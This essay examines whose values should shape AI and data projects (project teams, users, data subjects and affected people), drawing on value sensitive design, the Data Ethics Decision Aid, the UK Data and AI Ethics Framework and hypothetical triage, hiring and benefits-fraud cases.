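# Whose values an AI data project should serve: project teams, users and the people in the data

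## Data subjects, project teams and what counts as a value

A data project is any organised effort to collect, share or analyse data, or to build a system from it, including an AI system. The project team is the people who commission, design, build and run it, and their choices favour some values over others, such as speed over caution or openness over privacy. Ethics guidance (the frameworks, worksheets, canvases and checklists for working through a project's moral questions) includes instructions to write those values down, usually starting with the team's own and its organisation's. The people whose records go into the project and the people the finished system judges rarely fill in the worksheet. They may care about other things, or mean something different by the same values, so whose values should count is an open question.

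### A hospital's triage model

A hypothetical hospital has a crowded emergency department, and its managers want the sickest patients to reach a doctor sooner. They hire developers, who train a model on the records of 200,000 past visits. The records include each patient's age, complaint, pulse, blood pressure, earlier diagnoses and outcome. When a new patient arrives, a triage nurse types in their details, and the model returns a score from 0 to 100 that roughly measures how likely they are to need urgent treatment. The nurse reads the score and decides who goes first.

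Real hospitals face the same choices. The EU's AI Act, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, classifies "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" as high-risk.

*Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* (2026) distinguishes between an AI system's output, the decision a person makes and the outcome that follows. In its example, an AI system recommends 30 mg of penicillin (the output), the doctor prescribes 50 mg instead (the decision), and the patient's pain is reduced (the outcome). In the emergency department, the score is the output, the order in which the nurse sends people through is the decision, and what then happens to them is the outcome. The developers shape only the output, but the patient has to live with the outcome and may never learn that there was a score.

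### Who is in the data, and who is not

Management and the developers form the project team. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the hospital would normally also be the data controller, the body that decides why and how the data is processed. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that organisations typically hold that role because they define how their employees handle personal data.

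A data subject is a person whom the data describes, whether or not that person ever uses the system. The legal meaning is narrower. Under the GDPR's Chapter I, *General provisions*, a data subject is an identified or identifiable natural person, and a name, a location or a genetic trait may be enough to identify someone. The European Commission confirms that the law does not cover the dead, although member states may make their own rules for them. Nor does it cover anonymous information, according to the recitals in Alston & Bird's *GDPR*, a pocket edition of the regulation. Both exclusions matter to the hospital. Some of its past patients have died, and their records hold much of the model's evidence about which symptoms come before a death. If the developers anonymise the files so that nobody can trace a record to a person, no data subjects remain in the legal sense, though the data still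 comes from the same people's illnesses. A debate about values needs the wider sense, which includes the dead and people whose records are anonymous. The legal definition looks fairly stable for now, because in October 2026 EU governments agreed to keep the existing definition of personal data in their negotiating position on amendments to the bloc's digital laws, as White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

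Future patients are a separate group. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), on a large dataset scraped from the web, uses the term "model subject" for the person about whom a model makes decisions, such as a job applicant whose application it screens. That person may or may not appear in the training data. *Towards An Automated AI Act FRIA Tool That Can Reuse GDPR's DPIA* (2025) similarly uses "AI subject" for a passenger going through automated passport control, and "user" for the immigration officer overseeing it. A new emergency patient is in the passenger's position. She also becomes a data subject when the nurse enters her details, but by then the developers have finished the model, and nobody could have identified her beforehand to ask her opinion of it.

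Two more terms overlap with these. The target group is the users or beneficiaries the team sets out to serve, here the triage nurses and future emergency patients. Members of this group may not all benefit. For example, the model may score a man too low because he has avoided doctors for twenty years and has a thin record. Affected people, the widest group, are everyone whose life the project may change. The AI Act's article on scope, as reproduced by ETO AGORA, lists "affected persons" separately from the companies that make, import or distribute AI systems.

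| | In the training records | Uses the model | In the target group | Life may change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital management | No | No | No | Somewhat |
| Developers | No | No | No | Hardly |
| Triage nurses | Sometimes, as staff who made the entries | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Past patient who never returns | Yes | No | No | Mainly if records leak |
| Past patient who comes back | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
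| Newcomer | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative who cares for a patient | Rarely | No | No | Yes |

A team that consults "users" will therefore hear from nurses. If it writes to everyone in the records instead, it will reach people who moved away years ago and miss the newcomer.

### Value sensitive design and its stakeholders

User-centred design, one of the most established design approaches, focuses on the person using the software. Kegalle, Salim and colleagues point out in *Applying Value Sensitive Design to Location-Based Services* (2026) that this improves usability but can overlook wider social and ethical effects. At the hospital, it might produce an interface that nurses like but leave the team knowing little about the people in the waiting room.

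Batya Friedman, an information scientist, introduced value sensitive design to consider a wider group of people. According to the Value Sensitive Design Lab's *About VSD*, the method dates from the 1990s and uses conceptual, empirical and technical study to account for human values throughout the design of a technology. Friedman and the psychologist Peter Kahn founded the lab after they joined the computer scientist Alan Borning at the University of Washington in 1999. The lab recommends a book by Friedman and David Hendry as the definitive account, and its second edition came out in 2026.

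The method's best-known distinction is between direct stakeholders, who interact with a system or its output, and indirect stakeholders, who do not but are affected by its use. Friedman, Kahn and Borning, in *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, illustrate it with computerised medical records, whose designers had often considered insurers, hospitals, doctors and nurses but given too little regard to patients' values, including privacy. *Methods*, a University of Washington teaching text, works through the same case and treats data subjects, such as drivers whose number plates a police camera reads, as a common kind of indirect stakeholder.

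People can move between the roles of direct and indirect stakeholder. In the textbook case, a doctor who falls ill goes from direct to indirect stakeholder, and patients who gain access to their own records become direct stakeholders. Someone can also be both, like the urban planner in Friedman and colleagues' example who runs a simulation of the city she lives in. Using a system directly does not necessarily give someone power over it. Assembly-line workers may use a system all day without any control over it, and the triage nurse could easily be in the same position.

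Indirect stakeholders need not be in the data. In Kegalle and colleagues' study of shared e-scooters, pedestrians have to share the pavement with scooters from a service they may never have signed up for. Chen and Zhu (2019), in *Towards Value-Sensitive Learning Analytics Design*, examined a tool that maps students' online class discussions. They counted future cohorts among its indirect stakeholders because instructors may compare them with the present one. Patients who come to the emergency department in five years' time will be in a similar position, because their scores will be based on how earlier patients fared.

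Friedman and colleagues concede that for some designs one could probably count every human being as an indirect stakeholder. Their rule of thumb is to give priority to people the system affects strongly and to large groups it affects somewhat. This is sensible, but in most projects the project team will have to judge what "strongly" means.

### Value, preference, interest and right

Friedman and colleagues define a value as "what a person or group of people consider important in life", and their examples include children, friendship and morning tea. Later work in the same tradition adds a focus on ethics and morality. For deciding who gets a say over a triage model, it is useful to treat a value as something a person holds to be important in life and can give reasons for. A preference is a liking for one option over another, and it may be temporary or have no reason behind it. An interest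 is whatever would make a person's life go better, whether or not they want it. A right is a claim on how other people act, which they must honour even when overriding it would suit more people.

Writers in the field do not consistently separate values from attitudes, preferences and rights. In *Designing Value-Centered Consent Interfaces*, Leimstädtner, Sörries and Müller-Birn (2024) follow medical research on decision-making and treat values as a person's attitudes and preferences toward the available options. Friedman and colleagues list privacy as a value and then define it as a claim, an entitlement or a right. A project team told to "identify the values" could reasonably look for any of these, and the resulting instructions would depend on which it chose.

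Suppose the hospital's developers must decide whether the model should use psychiatric history. Marta, a past patient, was treated for depression ten years ago. On a form, she ticks the box that keeps psychiatric notes out. That is a preference. To follow it, the team would drop the field or, if it decides by majority, drop it when most people tick the same box.

A conversation might bring out why Marta ticked the box. A doctor once put her stomach pain down to nerves when she had gallstones, and she wants medical staff to believe her when she says something hurts. Dropping the field is one way to respect that. The developers could also keep the field and hide it from the nurse, or test whether patients with a psychiatric diagnosis get lower scores than equally sick patients without one. If they do, correcting the scores might serve Marta's value better than dropping the field, since a model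 can underrate these patients based on other fields even without the diagnosis.

Suppose Marta comes back with chest pain. Her interest is in surviving a heart attack. Some psychiatric drugs affect the heart's rhythm, so the field may well make the scores more accurate for patients like her. In that case, using it would serve her interest but go against her preference. A cardiologist may be a better judge of this than Marta is. Of the four notions, interest gives experts the most room to decide for other people, and therefore to be wrong about their lives.

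When a data subject has a right, the team does not add up everyone's interests to decide whether to respect it. The GDPR gives data subjects rights including access, erasure and objection, within legal limits. If Marta has a valid objection to the use of her record, the team must remove the record, even if every other patient is content and the model gets slightly worse. How far this priority should extend is less settled. Friedman and colleagues ask designers whether moral values, such as a right to privacy, should outweigh or even trump non-moral ones, such as aesthetic preferences.

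### Stated and enacted values

Project teams also have values, and their stated values (the ones they write down) may differ from their enacted values (the ones their choices serve). Friedman and colleagues recommend that design teams investigate this gap between what people say and what they do.

Suppose the hospital's stated value is "the sickest first", and 50 of every 1,000 people who arrive need urgent treatment. If the nurses fast-track everyone who scores above 70, they send 100 people through, including 40 of the 50 urgent cases, and the other 10 wait when they should not. If they lower the cutoff to 50, they send 250 people through and catch 48 of the 50, but 202 people who could have waited now take up the doctors' time. If management picks 70 because it has a waiting-time target to meet, it is acting on throughput rather than its stated value. It may have good reasons, since doctors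 who rush through 250 patients also miss things. But a patient who read the statement of values would not know that management had made this trade-off.

Many such choices look purely technical. In *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets*, Ciston (2025) stresses that the people who make and use a dataset decide which attributes of a patient the model takes into account. Taking "no position" on a dataset's ethical questions is still taking a position. The spatial scale of UrbanSim, a city simulation that Friedman and colleagues describe, was also such a choice. The UrbanSim team committed itself to fairness, which included not privileging one mode of transport over another. To model walking, the simulation needed a finer spatial scale than it needed for car traffic. With the coarser scale, the team could still have stated its commitment to fairness in every document,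 but the results would have left out pedestrians.

Hospitals ask for informed consent out of respect for patients' autonomy. But Leimstädtner and colleagues, who worked with patients at a university hospital's psychosomatic unit, cite research showing that common designs for consent screens put data collectors' values ahead of patients' values.

### Three views on whose values should count

On one view, a project team should start from its own values and those of its target group. On a second, rights, widely shared principles and the decisions of elected bodies should settle which values a project serves, regardless of what the people close to it want. On a third, the values of the people affected should come first, including those of data subjects who will never use the system or benefit from it.

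## The case for starting from the values of the project team and its target group

Some Dutch civil servants begin the ethical review of a data project by writing down what they care about. They do this with the Data Ethics Decision Aid (DEDA), a large poster of questions that a team works through around a table. The Data School, a research and teaching group at Utrecht University, developed it with the city of Utrecht. Franzke, Muis and Schäfer (2021) reported in *Data Ethics Decision Aid (DEDA)* that more than 30 Dutch government organisations were using it and that some had made it obligatory for sensitive projects. DEDA is a good test of starting from a team's own values because it explicitly puts them first, and its developers have published a good deal about how they made it and how teams behave when they use it.

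### A session with the Data Ethics Decision Aid

The current version of the Data School's *Data Ethics Decision Aid (DEDA)*, version 4.0, is dated October 2025. According to the *Data Ethics Decision Aid Handbook* (2026), four to eight people sit around each poster for three to four hours. The organiser picks one of their organisation's projects and invites people from different disciplines.

Before any discussion, each participant works alone to write down one or two personal values and one or two values of the organisation, each on its own sticky note. The notes remind them during the session of what is important to them. If the triage hospital held a session, a manager might write "the sickest first" and "efficiency", a developer "accuracy" and a nurse "kindness".

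The group then answers 49 questions together. The first six cover the reason for the project, its goal, the actions that will follow from the results and any problems the group already sees. The next 22 are technical questions about data sources, algorithms, anonymisation, visualisation, access and reuse. The last 21 are about privacy, bias, communication, the organisation and the future. When the group lacks an answer, or sees that somebody needs to do something, it writes an action point.

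Several of the questions are about people who don't take part in the discussion. Under question 5, participants list the stakeholders and say who or what the project will affect. Question 11 is about groups missing from the data. Question 37 is about how stakeholders are "actively involved in this project", question 38 about whether they can object to the results, and question 39 about whether and when they can opt out. The version that Franzke and colleagues published had questions on objections and opting out but none on active involvement, so the Data School now gives more attention to the people affected. A hospital team answering question 37 honestly might have to say that stakeholders aren't involved, and could make that an action point.

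At the end, participants pick up their sticky notes again. Each person says whether and where the project reflects their values and sticks the notes next to the matching questions. In an example from the Data School's handbook, someone who wrote down "transparency" finds from the answers that the project is not transparent at all. The group should then discuss what to change. Some values turn out to be irrelevant, such as loyalty in a project that anonymously counts passers-by. Four concluding questions follow, including on what conditions the project can go ahead and how far "organizational values and personal values" are sufficiently safeguarded.

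### The Data Ethics Canvas and the UK framework

The Data Ethics Canvas, published in 2017 by the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, is shorter and looser. *Brokering Ethics* (Worth, Panagiotidou and Simperl, 2025) describes its current version, from June 2021, as a single page with 15 bubbles of questions in four coloured areas. People downloaded it 3,525 times in 2024. Users do not write down their values first, and they can take the bubbles in any order. One question is whether they routinely build in the "thoughts, ideas and considerations of people affected by your project". Still, users judge their answers largely by their own standards. One user interviewed for the paper thought that the Open Data Institute wanted the Canvas to guide people through "their own ethical framework" without telling them what was right or wrong.

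The UK government's *Data and AI Ethics Framework*, updated on 18 December 2025, starts from seven principles: transparency, accountability, fairness, privacy, safety, societal impact and environmental sustainability. It does not require public servants to name values of their own. The principles can conflict, for instance when a team needs more demographic data to detect bias but collecting it would intrude on people's privacy. The first approach the framework lists for such trade-offs is "engaging with affected communities to understand values and impacts".

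The British *Data and AI Ethics Framework* explicitly includes data subjects' values. Its recommended actions on societal impact include co-design workshops or focus groups with the people a project is likely to affect most, because project teams often "do not sufficiently reflect the social and demographic characteristics of affected groups". But the team still decides whether two principles are in tension, which communities to approach and what to do with their answers. The passage on trade-offs offers approaches that "can help", which is weaker wording than the "must" used for legal duties.

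In *Seeing Like a Toolkit*, Wong, Madaio and Merrill (2023) read 27 AI ethics toolkits collected in 2021, 16 of them from technology companies. Most addressed technical staff. Many told these readers to engage with stakeholders but gave little help with finding the right people or with what to do once they had found them. Outsiders mostly gave the team information or received it, without any power to shape the design. The Algorithmic Equity Toolkit was an exception, written for community groups and supplying questions to put to policymakers and vendors. Wong and colleagues studied the toolkits' texts and did not watch anyone use them, and their selection, now five years old, was never meant to be representative. The British framework, which links to outside resources on public engagement, does better than most of these toolkits.

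### Why guidance is written for the team

The simplest explanation for starting from the team's values is that the *Data and AI Ethics Framework* is mainly for people who design, build, maintain or use data projects in the public sector, such as developers, analysts and procurement staff. A patient, for example, could do little with a question about how the team checks the quality of its datasets.

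The people who write guidance also develop it with practitioners. In December 2015 and January 2016, the makers of DEDA interviewed eight experts who worked for or with the municipality of Utrecht, for about 50 minutes each. Franzke and colleagues list, among others, a privacy officer, a security officer, an open data coordinator and an analyst whose company sold datasets to municipalities. The same group commented on the prototypes in two focus groups, and ten researchers and practitioners then tried out the first stable version. None of the participants described took part as a resident whose data the city held. That may be one reason why Franzke and colleagues, as they admit, were unaware in the first versions of how urgent communication between the municipality and citizens was.

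The UK Government Digital Service's Responsible Data and AI team collected feedback from more than 100 users across government through surveys, workshops and interviews, as it explains in *Building trust in data and AI* (2025). It also worked with the Alan Turing Institute, a research institute, and with civil society organisations such as Connected by Data. So people outside government had some influence, though mostly through organisations and experts.

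Ethics guidance protects people only if project teams use it, which is a good reason to listen to practitioners. Computer Weekly's *Government updates data ethics framework* reports that, before the 2020 revision of the British framework, officials found "little awareness" of it across government. They then asked practitioners why they had not used it and what would make them more likely to, according to the glossary and methodology of the *Data Ethics Framework* (2020). The Government Digital Service's *Guidance for AI adoption* describes a plan for an interactive version, also meant to make the guidance more user-friendly for teams. In both cases, officials in effect treated the project team as the user of the guidance.

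DEDA's developers judged its success mainly by whether it made people who work with data more aware of ethical issues. During 12 workshops in 2018 and early 2019, Franzke and colleagues collected 136 surveys in which participants rated five statements before and after the session, such as "I can formulate my gut feeling on the ethical pitfalls of data projects". Ratings rose on all five statements, and rose most among participants who had rated their knowledge as low.

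This is weak evidence for anything beyond awareness. The answers were self-reported, as Franzke and colleagues acknowledge, and people who have just spent an afternoon on data ethics will probably feel they know more about it. None of the five statements is about the people in the data, so a team could give itself the highest scores after planning a project that those people would hate.

### Accountability, power to act and ownership

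One good reason to start with the team's values is that the team has to answer for what it does. The *Data and AI Ethics Framework* requires a named senior responsible owner for each project, and the public body stays responsible for every decision made with the system's help, even if it bought the system from a supplier. If the triage model fails, saying that the patients' panel liked it will be a poor excuse. Managers who know they will have to defend a cutoff of 70 in public should be able to say what they valued when they chose it.

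Data subjects also benefit when a team states its values. Franzke and colleagues point out that a DEDA session leaves a record, and that journalists, council members or citizens could ask to see how the team reached its decisions. A statement of values lets outsiders show that the team broke its word, when otherwise they could only complain about the result.

The team is also the only party that can change the project directly. Developers can remove a field or lower a threshold in an afternoon, but Marta, the patient who does not want her psychiatric history in the model, can do neither. Two of the people Worth and colleagues interviewed said that using the Canvas had stopped a project by showing that it was too risky. Others said that it had allowed a project to go ahead because the team found ways to deal with its concerns. These are recollections, and nobody had formally evaluated the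 effects, but they suggest that a discussion among insiders can change a decision.

A workshop in September 2018 shows how this can happen. It was one of eleven DEDA workshops whose field notes Siffels, van den Berg and colleagues (2022) analysed in *Public Values and Technological Change*. A large government organisation wanted to modernise its website, and the team was considering whether to tailor the site to each visitor. At first the team saw nothing controversial in this. During the session, the participants connected the choice with equality. If each citizen saw a different page, citizens would no longer have the same access to government information, and somebody would have to decide what each of them did not see. Without an outsider telling them so, the participants concluded that they had no mandate to settle this and that politicians should decide.

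The third argument is that people are more likely to keep to a value if they recognise it as their own, particularly when a deadline is approaching and the person who wrote the official principles is absent. The history of DEDA gives this some support. Its first prototype looked too much like a generic list of values and rules, and offered little guidance for a specific project. A later version ended with a summary of ethical theories such as utilitarianism and virtue ethics. The researchers who tested it coped well, but civil servants found that step too complex and at times confusing, so the developers replaced it with a review of the project in light of the organisation's own values. Franzke and colleagues quote with approval an analysis according to which DEDA's questions appeal to "the ethos that an organization has and wants to maintain".

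All this shows that civil servants find their own values easier to work with, but not whether they then keep to them. Neither Franzke and colleagues nor Worth and colleagues compared teams that started from their own values with teams that started from somebody else's, so the motivational argument, though plausible, is still untested.

The case for starting with the team also depends heavily on what the team values. Siffels and colleagues found that civil servants usually put the citizen first, but their few workshops with companies went differently. At one large company, a participant proposed that everyone pretend, for the sake of efficiency, that the clients did not matter. Another could think of only one value besides profit that counted in the organisation, a good reputation. The researchers stress that their experience with companies is limited. Even so, a method that appeals to an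 organisation's ethos depends on that ethos being a good one, so the case is stronger for a municipality than for a firm that makes its money from the data.

Discussing values around a poster also takes only an afternoon, whereas recruiting a fair cross-section of data subjects, explaining the project to them and listening properly may take months. If a city only wants to count passers-by anonymously, that discussion is probably enough.

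### User-centred design and "user need"

A team that consults only its own members may build something that suits nobody else. User-centred design is the standard remedy. Designers study the people who will use a product, write down what these people are trying to do, build a rough version, watch users try it and revise it. The team keeps control of the project but has to test its assumptions on users.

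British officials have included user needs in their data ethics guidance for years. The seven principles in the 2018 version of the Data Ethics Framework, the first, included using data in proportion to user needs, according to Computer Weekly. Horton (2025) notes in *GDS updating Data Ethics Framework* that "define public benefit and user need" was one of five specific actions in the 2020 version. Under the current version, teams record which user need the project addresses and return to user needs throughout.

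Keeping data use proportionate to users' needs can protect the people in the data. If triage nurses have no use for a patient's employment history, the hospital should not collect it. Asking for a defined need also discourages projects started mainly because the technology is available. The *Data and AI Ethics Framework* tells teams to consider alternatives if they cannot explain how data or AI solves a defined problem.

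Much depends on who counts as a user. The glossary of the 2020 *Data Ethics Framework* defines a user broadly, as anyone whom the project affects, directly or indirectly. That would include every data subject the project affects. But the next entry defines user needs as the needs that a user has "of a service", which the service must meet to get the right outcome for them. This definition poorly fits a patient who fears a data leak, because she needs nothing from the triage model except to be left alone. The current framework has some of the same ambiguity, because under "understand your users" teams are to identify the groups most likely to gain or lose from the project, whether or not those people use anything.

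When users and data subjects want the same thing, the ambiguity does little harm. Triage nurses want the sickest patients to go first, and so do most patients. A project team that talks to nurses will therefore find many of the faults that patients would care about, though perhaps not Marta's.

Hiring is a harder case. Suppose 1,000 people apply for ten posts and 100 of them would do the job well. The employer's screening tool shortlists 50 people, of whom 45 are suitable. The recruiters, who are the tool's users, will be pleased, because nine out of ten people they interview are suitable. But the tool has also rejected 55 suitable applicants whom the recruiters will never meet.

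Precision, as the Data School's handbook explains, is the share of the tool's positive results that are correct, here 45 out of 50, or 90%. Recall is the share of suitable people whom the tool finds, here 45 out of 100, or 45%. According to the handbook, the right criteria depend on the kind of output an algorithm gives, such as a number or a yes-or-no answer. In hiring, they also depend on whose interests one considers. Recruiters experience the tool's precision every day, while applicants suffer from its low recall without knowing it. Even careful tests with recruiters are unlikely to reveal the low recall.

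The employer can fairly reply that the shortlist had only 50 places, so even a perfect tool would have turned away 50 of the 100 suitable applicants. Of those 100, 90 would have ended up without the job in any case. Applicants also compete with one another, so they have no single interest for a designer to serve.

This answer covers how many people the tool rejects, but not which people. Suppose that 40 of the 100 suitable applicants had spent two years or more caring for a child or a parent, and that the tool rejected all 40 because of the gap in their employment. The other 60 would then have had a 75% chance of reaching the shortlist. The employer would still have 45 good candidates for ten posts and no reason to complain. If other employers bought the same tool, the same 40 people would be rejected repeatedly. Equality law might help some of them, but serving the employer's needs as a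 user would not.

An opt-out does not help much here either, because an applicant who refuses the screening may no longer be considered. The *Data and AI Ethics Framework* describes a similar problem with consent, where an employee may worry that saying no will harm their position at work. It notes the same imbalance between people and the state, because someone who needs a passport or welfare benefits cannot go elsewhere. In such cases, consent is rarely a valid legal basis for using the data. If an unequal relationship makes consent unreliable, it should also make a team cautious about letting the stronger party define the need.

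### Where data subjects' values drop out

In a DEDA session, the values of people outside the organisation can get lost at four steps: when the organiser sends invitations, when participants name values, when they interpret them and when they carry out the closing check. Defenders of the method have a reply for each step, but some replies are better than others.

The workshop's organiser invites colleagues, and the Data School's handbook recommends an interdisciplinary group so that participants can complement each other's expertise. It does not mention the expertise of patients or benefit claimants. In the workshops that Siffels and colleagues describe, the host organisation assembled a group of project employees, policy advisers and subject specialists, often with the data protection officer. Even some insiders were involved late. At one large municipality, the data protection officer had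 not heard of the project until he arrived at the workshop.

The Canvas lets its users invite anyone, but they too mostly keep to their own organisation. Worth and colleagues interviewed 22 users between January and April 2025, and the vast majority had used it only with people from the organisation that ran the project. A couple gave examples that included some outsiders. The sample was small and leaned towards enthusiasts. Seven interviewees worked for the Open Data Institute, and two of the researchers worked there part-time. Enthusiasts probably take more care over whom they invite than an average team does, so ordinary use may well include even fewer outsiders.

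A defender can say that this meeting is the wrong place for data subjects. Staff speak more freely about a project's weaknesses when no patients are present, and one patient could hardly represent 200,000. A team can also consult people separately. Some Canvas users mapped the organisations and people around a project, then brought those stakeholders into a workshop. The British framework goes further and recommends bringing teams and affected communities together to discuss what could go wrong. These are good reasons for holding two meetings, but they do not justify holding only the internal one, which seems to be the usual practice.

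The people in the room then name the values. At the hospital, Marta wants medical staff to believe her when she says something hurts, but this will appear on a sticky note only if somebody happens to think of it. "Accuracy" does not cover it, because a score can be accurate on average and still lead nurses to doubt patients like her.

Civil servants do try to consider the values of people who are not in the room, and Siffels and colleagues give the example that best answers this criticism. In October 2018 a small municipality wanted an algorithm to identify residents at high risk of money trouble, so that it could offer them help early. Throughout the three-hour session, participants kept asking when a citizen would feel "happy and glad". They realised that an unannounced visit from an official could seem patronising and invasive. They wanted to approach people without labels or judgement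 and to make them an offer they could refuse.

The project team does have to guess the values of the people in the data. The participants could work out that a visit might offend, but not how many people in debt would prefer a letter, or would rather the municipality had never calculated their risk. The Data School's handbook encourages such guesswork, saying that a bad gut feeling about a project, even an unfounded one, is often a good indication of how third parties see the algorithm. That may be true of a feeling that something is wrong, but relying on the absence of such a feeling is riskier, because people who have never been in debt may feel comfortable with a project that would horrify someone who has. Surveys that ask practitioners and the public the same questions are a better test of how well teams guess.

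Next, the participants interpret the values. This step is easy to miss because everyone seems to agree on words such as "respect" and "wellbeing". Franzke and colleagues build on ethical pluralism, the idea that striking moral differences between cultures can often come from different interpretations of shared norms. By that theory, participants who agree on a word for a sticky note may still mean different things by it. In the debt project, the team agreed on citizens' wellbeing as the goal, which could mean early help to one resident and being left in peace to another. At the hospital, a developer may think that anonymised records show respect, while Marta thinks of the doctor who blamed her gallstones on nerves.

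In the handbook's exercise, participants place each note where they think the project reflects the value "most positively" and explain their choice to the group. Colleagues can disagree, and the group also uses the poster to discuss which values suffer. But Marta, unlike the note's author, is not there to defend a reading of the note.

One reply is that somebody has to do the interpreting, and turning "respect" into a decision about a database field takes technical knowledge. A mixed group also helps. The nurse has seen patients whom doctors did not believe and may read "respect" much as Marta does. The *Data and AI Ethics Framework* therefore advises assembling diverse teams or, if that is impossible, noting the gaps in the team's understanding and looking for other people who can fill them. Diversity among staff reduces the problem, although all of them, unlike the patients, work for the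 hospital.

Finally, the closing check tests the values that participants wrote down at the beginning. Even if the hospital team has answered that patients are not involved, cannot object to the results and cannot opt out, the project may still represent "the sickest first", "efficiency" and "accuracy" well. The participants could then truthfully report that their personal and organisational values are safe. Project evaluation in the British framework has a similar emphasis. Teams should check that the system still meets user needs and its intended use, though they should also monitor whether it harms some groups more than others.

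The Data School could answer that participants also have to review all their action points and decide on what conditions the project can proceed. A conscientious team would make patient involvement one of those conditions, but the procedure does not require it, and not every team is conscientious. When a city council made an ethical assessment compulsory for every data project, some project managers treated their DEDA workshop as a *moetje*, something they had to do. Siffels and colleagues saw participants use the ethical issues they had found to improve how they presented a project, for example by calling it a pilot. The assessments came too late to change much else. Follow-up is also uncertain for the Canvas, since people who ran workshops with it often told Worth and colleagues that they did not know whether anyone had acted on the results.

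The organiser could partly fix this by speaking to a dozen patients beforehand, or reading through old complaints, and putting the values that emerge on the table on notes of a different colour. The group would then have to say where the project reflects a value such as "being believed", and an empty space next to that note would be hard to overlook. The team would still choose the patients and interpret what they said. Siffels and colleagues, who moderate these workshops, tell participants that a session can show where the ethical problems are but cannot replace the political or public discussion that a project may need.

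## The case for rights, shared principles and elected bodies

The civil servants who left the question of a personalised government website to politicians thought they had no mandate to settle it. Their reasoning could be extended to argue that a data project should be held to standards that none of its parties chose. The project team, its target group and the people in the data all have a stake in the result, so none of them can judge impartially whose values should prevail.

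People who hold this view disagree about where the standards should come from. Some start from human rights, which they treat as a minimum every project must meet. Others look for principles that people with different moral outlooks could all accept, or leave the choice to an elected body that acts for the public. A project can combine all three.

### What people value and what is right

Suppose the triage hospital surveys 1,000 patients, and 620 of them think people who arrive drunk should wait longer than equally sick people who arrive sober. The hospital has learned what these patients think, but it still does not know whether it should lower the scores of drunk people, and surveying another 10,000 patients would not help.

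In *Design for values*, Van de Poel (2024), an ethicist of technology at Delft, also distinguishes between what people find important and what is morally valuable. Some people find it important to treat others differently because of their gender, race or age, but this does not make discrimination morally valuable. Van de Poel therefore defines values as what people have reason to value, which is narrower than Friedman and colleagues' definition of values as whatever people consider important in life.

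The main argument for outside standards starts from this gap:

1. Interviews, surveys and workshops show what people value, which is a fact about those people.
2. People can be mistaken in what they value.
3. So no collection of such facts can settle, by itself, what a project ought to do.
4. A team that acts on people's answers must therefore also use some standard to judge them, for instance to decide which answers count and which matter most.
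5. The team should be able to state and defend that standard, and for this it needs an ethical theory.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) uses much of this reasoning against the idea that developers could make AI ethical just by training it on people's choices. Developers would still have to decide whose choices to include, and whether to leave out people who behave in clearly unethical ways.

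In design research, critics have mostly aimed the argument at value sensitive design. The philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits objected that the method cannot distinguish "genuine moral values from mere preferences, wishes, and whims" of the people involved. Jacobs and Huldtgren (2018), in *Why value sensitive design needs ethical commitments*, build on this objection. They argue that even proof that everybody holds a certain value would not show that anybody should hold it, and they call moving straight from one to the other the naturalistic fallacy. They still want designers to listen to stakeholders, who can point out which values matter and suggest trade-offs, but they think ethical theory should supply the standard.

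Jacobs and Huldtgren recommend a mid-level theory, meaning a handful of principles for one field. The best-known example is the set that doctors use: respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. Grand theories such as utilitarianism are often too abstract to tell a designer what to do. Reasoning from one case to the next is more concrete, but it tends to hide the principle that connects the cases. Mid-level principles also suit a mixed team, because a utilitarian and a follower of Kant can both accept respect for autonomy without agreeing on why it matters.

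Few projects follow this advice. In *Toward a Clearer Process for Value Sensitive Artificial Intelligence*, Cociancig and Heuer (2026) reviewed 37 studies that applied value sensitive design to AI and found only two that derived their values from an explicit ethical theory. For most values, researchers drew more often on the literature or their own outlook than on the people they studied. According to the review, Friedman and Hendry defend the method's neutrality on the grounds that moral discourse is "rife with disagreement", and they think it makes the method more adaptable.

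The first three steps of the argument are hard to dispute, but the last is weaker. "Patients should have a say in how a hospital uses their records" is also a moral principle, and a team that holds it has a reason to act on what patients tell it. So the argument applies to projects that follow a survey without giving a reason, but not to every project that puts affected people's values first.

### Adaptive preferences

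People can also want too little because they have adjusted their preferences to bad circumstances. Gabriel quotes the economist Amartya Sen, who observed that someone with a life of misfortune and little hope "may be more easily reconciled to deprivations" than people who grew up with more. Developers who train an AI system on these "adaptive preferences" may build entrenched discrimination into it.

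Ruth, a hypothetical claimant, has received benefits for eleven years. Officials have read her bank statements, asked who stays overnight and once counted the toothbrushes in her bathroom. The municipality now wants to detect fraud by comparing claimants' records with their water use, and it asks them whether they mind. Ruth says she doesn't, because she stopped expecting privacy long ago. (Hiding an objection for fear of looking suspicious would be a different problem.) If 80% of claimants answered as Ruth does, but only 40% of other residents would accept the same check, a team that followed the answers would monitor claimants more closely because officials had already worn down their resistance.

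Better information may not change Ruth's answer, since she may know exactly what the municipality plans to do. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum argues in *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001) that anyone who defends universal norms has to distinguish among people's actual desires, and that "some existing preferences are actually bad bases for social policy". Her standard is a list of central human capabilities, roughly what people must be able to do and be to live well. The list includes many capabilities that people over the ages have preferred not to grant to women.

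This way of thinking also carries a risk. Ruth may have considered the matter and decided that she cares more about prompt payment than about her water meter. An official who calls her preference adaptive is telling her that she doesn't know her own mind, which poor people are often told. It would be safer to use the idea only in favor of more protection. The municipality should not protect Ruth less than other residents because she expects little, and if she asks for more protection, it should not explain her request away.

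### Human rights as a floor

A right protects Ruth no matter how little she expects. In *Designing for Human Rights in AI*, Aizenberg and van den Hoven (2020) base a design method on the four values underlying the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights: dignity, freedom, equality and solidarity. They treat human rights as moral and social values and leave aside their legal interpretation, so a team that uses the method may do more than the law requires.

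Dignity is the central value in their scheme. Drawing on the philosopher Moshe Halbertal, they list three ways to violate it: humiliating people by making them helpless, using them merely as a means, and treating them as superfluous. If the municipality gave Ruth a fraud score that she could neither see nor contest, it would humiliate her in this sense, even if the score did not bother her.

Gabriel sees much to recommend human rights as a standard for AI, partly because people support them for different reasons. Some believe that human life is sacred, some see rights as part of a contract between state and citizen, and others regard them as a tried and tested way to reduce harm. Scholars have found justifications for human rights in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought.

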